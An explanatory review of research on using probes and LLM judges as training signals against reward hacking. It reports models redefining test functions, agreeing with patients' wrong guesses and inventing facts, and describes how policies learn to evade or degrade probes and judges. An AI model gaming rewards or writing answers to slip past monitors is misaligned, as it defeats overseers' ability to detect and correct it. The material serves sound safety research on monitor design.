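Wong, Engels and Nanda measured how much this matters in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They built three training environments with flawed rewards and trained Qwen3-4B in them with GRPO. They did not prompt or fine-tune the model to cheat beforehand. They ran each set-up with ten different random seeds.

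| Environment | Reward | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 points if the tests pass, 0.5 if the code compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess | Agree with the patient |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share that are true, and quality | Add many facts, including false ones |

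In the coding environment, one monitor was an attention-pooling probe that read the current policy's activations and was trained on data from outside the environment. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, prompted to act as a judge. An answer lost points whenever a monitor flagged it.

Neither penalty worked well. In most runs, the model still ended up hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if it produced more hacks than correct answers, or if its rate of correct answers fell to less than half the original. The model solved slightly more problems after training with the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. A model trained without the loophole did far better than either.

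They then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, both at preventing hacking and at letting the model learn to code. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, whereas a real monitor repeats its mistakes, and its accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how far training can exploit them.

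Four language models used as judges had similar accuracy on the fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The final policy solved 19.4% of problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

### What a hack is worth

Wong and colleagues explain the results with the artificial monitors by comparing average rewards. A hack passes the tests and compiles, so it earns 3.5 points. If a flag costs 3 points and the monitor flags 90% of hacks, a hack is worth

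3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. The model solves about 35% of problems at the time when hacking tends to break out. An honest attempt is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, minus 0.3 because the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest work. That leaves about 1.25, so training favours the honest attempt.

With these rewards, hacking and trying earn the same expected reward when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − p/2, where p is the fraction of problems the model solves. A monitor with random errors can therefore make more mistakes when the problems are easier. It needs to be right 82.5% of the time if the model solves 35% of problems, but only 75% of the time if the model solves half of them.

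These averages can mislead with a real monitor. Even if the monitor catches 90% of hacks overall, it may always miss one kind, and a hack of that kind earns the full 3.5 points, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs ended up hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could initially solve 49%. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on average with the easier problems. Wong and colleagues suggest that more correct answers give training more good behaviour to reinforce. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference, so the easier problems seem to do more than delay hacking.

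### The more favourable results of 2025

In 2025, Wong had reported better results with an earlier version of the coding environment, in a project that Engels and Nanda advised. None of the three runs trained with a penalty from a linear probe ended up hacking, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With an artificial monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs hacked. One suggested explanation was that the probe detected something that comes before a hack.

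Three runs are too few to support a strong conclusion. If half of all runs end in hacking, all three will avoid it one time in eight. The earlier runs also lasted 200 steps instead of 400, and the probe had a simpler design. The 2026 results are better evidence because they come from longer runs and more seeds, but they don't show that every activation-based penalty fails. With a large enough penalty, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built limited cheating to a few percent of passing solutions.

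### Penalising flagged answers or leaving them out

Training with a probe penalty can also make the probe less accurate. Representation drift is the change in a probe's score for the same text when the activations come from the trained model instead of the original one. Probe scores range from 0 to 1, and after training with the ordinary probe penalty, drift averaged −0.24. With that much drift, an answer that scored 0.70 on the original model's activations would score about 0.46 on the trained model's.

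Hacking first spread through answers that the probe missed even when it read the original model's activations. The activations drifted only after hacking was already common. A developer who measures only drift would therefore see nothing wrong in the early stages, when stopping the run would do the most good.

The alternative to a penalty is screening, or dropping flagged answers from the update, as ProFIL does with padded reasoning. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, screening with a probe produced no drift, but the model still learned to hack in some runs. Screening with a judge was no better than penalising.

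Other experiments suggest that screening is weak at preventing hacks even when the filter makes no mistakes. In Wong's 2025 runs with perfect labels, the hacking rate stayed near zero with penalties but rose to 0.9% with screening. Across all the monitors in those experiments, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles where a forbidden file contained the target. Removing every answer that opened the file prevented cheating in only one of three runs, while all their activation-based penalties prevented it. One likely reason is that screening leaves related behaviour untouched. In Wong's runs, attempts to replace the test function kept growing more common even though the filter removed every successful hack.

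The size of a penalty involves a similar trade-off. Wong and colleagues measured relative penalty size by dividing the average penalty early in training by the average size of the rest of the reward. Runs with a higher ratio hacked less (a correlation of −0.65) but tended to show more drift. Light penalties didn't stop hacking at all. With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

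Wong and colleagues got the best results in the coding environment with a probe trained on answers from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, no run hacked and there was no drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, about as large as with the ordinary probe. A training run can therefore look completely successful and still leave the probe too unreliable for monitoring.

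### Designs that did better

They applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used the probe for screening instead of penalties, and used a more capable judge.

In medical chat, the original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved version cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, but agreement with physicians fell by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced sycophancy as well as the improved probe penalty did, with no loss of agreement with physicians.

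The biographies were harder. The improved judge fully suppressed hallucination, cutting it by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. That probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to invent facts. Easier topics and screening, which had helped in medical chat, made the probe's results slightly worse here. None of these choices is safe to copy into a new environment without testing.

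### Refitting the probe as the model changes

If a probe goes out of date as the model trains, an obvious remedy is to keep training the probe too. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares fixed probes with probes refitted after every update of the model. It uses the most direct kind of training, in which the gradient passes through the probe into the activations.

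Two of their models complied with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, whose developers gave it no safeguards, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour. The models wrote answers, and a probe gave each token a score z, with positive scores for harmful text. The loss was the average of

max(0, 1 + z)

plus a KL penalty to preserve ordinary behaviour. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. To refit the probe, the researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled texts through the current model and continued the probe's training on the new activations.

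With fixed probes, this loss fell to zero, but the models stayed harmful. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim, remained above 0.40 out of 1 for every model and type of probe. Refitted probes lowered the scores much further, and the models kept at least 95% of their general ability. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama.

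Refitting also worked for honesty. MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. The reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 on it before training, 0.63 after training with a single linear probe and 0.75 after training with several together.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. For harmfulness, these reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Linear probes could therefore still detect both, at least in text from the same datasets.

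The harmlessness results look less good when you read the replies. At most 1% were explicit refusals. More often, the model reinterpreted the request as an innocent one or wrote something that only looked like help. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss specifies which activations to avoid but not what a good reply would contain. The honesty answers, however, stayed coherent and usually challenged the false premise.

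### Freezing the scorer

Fel and colleagues took the opposite approach on the same two models. They ran each answer through a frozen scorer and made the reward depend on where the scorer's activations lay along a direction from harmless to harmful text, without passing the gradient through the score.

The next table compares the two methods. Each pair of figures gives Mistral first and Llama second. The third column shows how well a probe fitted before training still works on the trained model.

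| Training | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUROC | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.87 | 98%, 98% |
| Refitted probe, with gradient | 0.16, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.52 | 98%, 90% |
| Reward from a frozen scorer | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.84, 0.85 | 80%, 86% |

The frozen scorer removed nearly all the harmful answers and left the old probe almost as accurate as before, but the models refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Each result comes from a single run.

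Freezing the copy may matter less than blocking the gradient. When Fel and colleagues computed the reward from the policy's own changing activations, the original probe kept the same AUROC of 0.84 and 0.85. On the number puzzles, its accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when the gradient passed through the score, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the gradient was blocked. A new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

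This seems to conflict with the drift that Wong and colleagues saw under ordinary penalties, which also block the gradient, possibly because their drift appeared after hacking had taken over, whereas the penalties on the number puzzles stopped the cheating within about ten updates. Another difference is that Wong's group scored the trained model's own answers, while Fel's group scored a fixed set of older texts.

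Longer training exposed a weakness in each method. After 400 updates with the gradient, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. A new probe still reached at least 0.83. The frozen scorer avoided this collapse, but the answers got worse, turning into long moralising passages or repeated refusals that the scorer rated as harmless. Freezing a scorer keeps the measurement the same, but the scorer can still miss problems such as poor writing, which is why *Features as Rewards* combined one with separate checks on writing quality.

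### An accurate correctness probe as the only reward

In a small student project at Stanford, an accurate probe failed suddenly when used as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on puzzles that involve combining a set of numbers to reach a target. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.982, whether the answer would be correct. They then continued training with the probe's estimate as the only reward, while a program checked the answers without affecting training.

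| Training step | Probe's estimate of correctness | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

By the end of training, the model's accuracy had fallen by 25 points, and the probe rated almost every answer as correct. The probe had learned to detect something that correlated with correct answers in its training data but no longer did after the model was trained. A second run, which began with an earlier version of the model, failed from the start, with accuracy falling from 0.30 to 0.17 as the probe's estimate rose to 0.99.

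The same probe was useful when the model couldn't learn from it. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 16 candidates raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Multiplying the probe's estimate by the checking program's reward also prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most a tenth of a point. But this method requires a program that can check the answers, and developers mostly want probes for tasks that have no such program.

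Yeung and Ramaswamy tested the probe as a reward only on this very small model. During training, they also updated the model that supplied the activations, so the result doesn't show what would have happened with a frozen scorer.

### Should anyone train on interpretability signals?

Some AI safety researchers think developers should never train on probes at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's outputs and never on the method used to find out how the model produced them. He argues that developers rely on that method to discover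 misbehaviour, and that training on it destroys it when they need it most.

The argument is that interpretability works like a test set. A developer who trains a model on a lie detector can no longer learn much from a reading of "honest", just as a school that teaches to the exam can't learn much from the results.

Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but allows two possible exceptions. One is an interpretability method so thorough that training could not get around it, which Byrnes considers unlikely. The other is a system built more like a brain, with separate parts for beliefs and desires. A signal read from the beliefs would train only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the signal measures. A frozen scorer is partly separated in this way. But the policy still chooses the text, and Byrnes acknowledges that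 a behaviour that happens to escape the signal would still be rewarded and become more common.

Nanda, a co-author of the study with three environments, makes the opposing case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a stand-in but forbid activations. Experiments can show which stand-ins fail under training. Activations might reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set, and doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

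Goodfire, where Fel and colleagues did their work, wants to go further by using interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and change what it learns before training on that data. The company has a commercial interest in this idea, so independent tests matter more than usual.

One critic replied to Nanda in the comments that AI companies will assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise, so a company would adopt training on a detector if it seemed to solve reward hacking, even without a second detector to confirm the result. Another commenter pointed out that a reward model with a linear output is already much like a probe on the last layer, and that years of training with such models haven't obviously ruined interpretability.

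The most specific disagreement is about refitting. Nanda worries more about probes that developers regularly refit than about fixed ones. If a model is trained on a fixed probe, a new probe may well still work afterward, but repeated refitting pushes the model to become hard to probe in general. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective, and the results of Libon and colleagues support this.

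Their results don't support the worry, since new linear probes worked on all three models. A toy experiment by Fel and colleagues gives it some support. They repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature from a small network. When they recalculated that direction every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could still read the feature well just before each new removal. When they recalculated it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could barely read the feature, but the network kept using it and a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly. This was a single run of a tiny network, and Fel and colleagues removed a direction instead of penalising a score. The experiment shows that the outcome Nanda fears is possible, but not how likely it is in a language model.

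A complete ban on training on probes now looks too strong, since in several experiments training on activations improved behaviour and left the information readable. But the critics still have a good argument, because a new probe needs labelled examples. Harmful answers are easy to recognise and label, but nobody has a ready supply of labelled examples of a model concealing its aims, which is where a developer would most want a test set. A sensible compromise is to train on probes for behaviour that people can check in other ways, and to keep some detectors out of training, including those for deception. The largest model that any of these groups trained had 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown how the biggest models would respond.

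### Checks to run

Drift is the easiest thing to check. Every 10 or 20 training steps, the developer runs a sample of the policy's latest answers through both the original model and the current one, and compares the probe's two scores for each answer. The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute. On Mistral, Fel and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees while the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84.

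Drift doesn't show whether either score is right, so the developer needs fresh labels for some of the answers. The developer can also use those labels to train a new probe on the current model and compare all three scores.

| Original probe on the original model | Original probe on the current model | New probe | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | The activations have drifted |
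| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | The answers have changed in ways the probe's training data didn't cover |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | A linear probe can no longer read the property at this layer |

In the last case, Fel and colleagues suggest trying a nonlinear probe, then another layer, and finally a separate model that reads the text. If the separate model succeeds, the behaviour can be detected from the text, but it may no longer be detectable from the policy's activations. An accurate new probe is also not evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

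The labels should come from a judge that played no part in training, and a different language model may not be independent enough. Wong and colleagues tried three new judges on answers from policies trained only against Qwen3 235B. Qwen's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and that of the new judges by 30% to 34%. Hidden tests, a record of which files changed, or a search for the facts in an answer are less likely to miss the errors that a language model misses. Running such a check during training takes little compute compared with what a lost run would waste. By step 40 of Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the probe's estimate had risen by 0.24 while accuracy had fallen by 0.04, and most of the damage came later.

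People also have to read the answers, because an automatic score reveals only the faults its designer thought of. Neither the fajitas nor the moralising would have stood out in a table of harmfulness scores. If 3% of answers have some new fault, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should be drawn at random from all the answers, not just the flagged ones, since the policy has been learning to write answers the probe doesn't flag.
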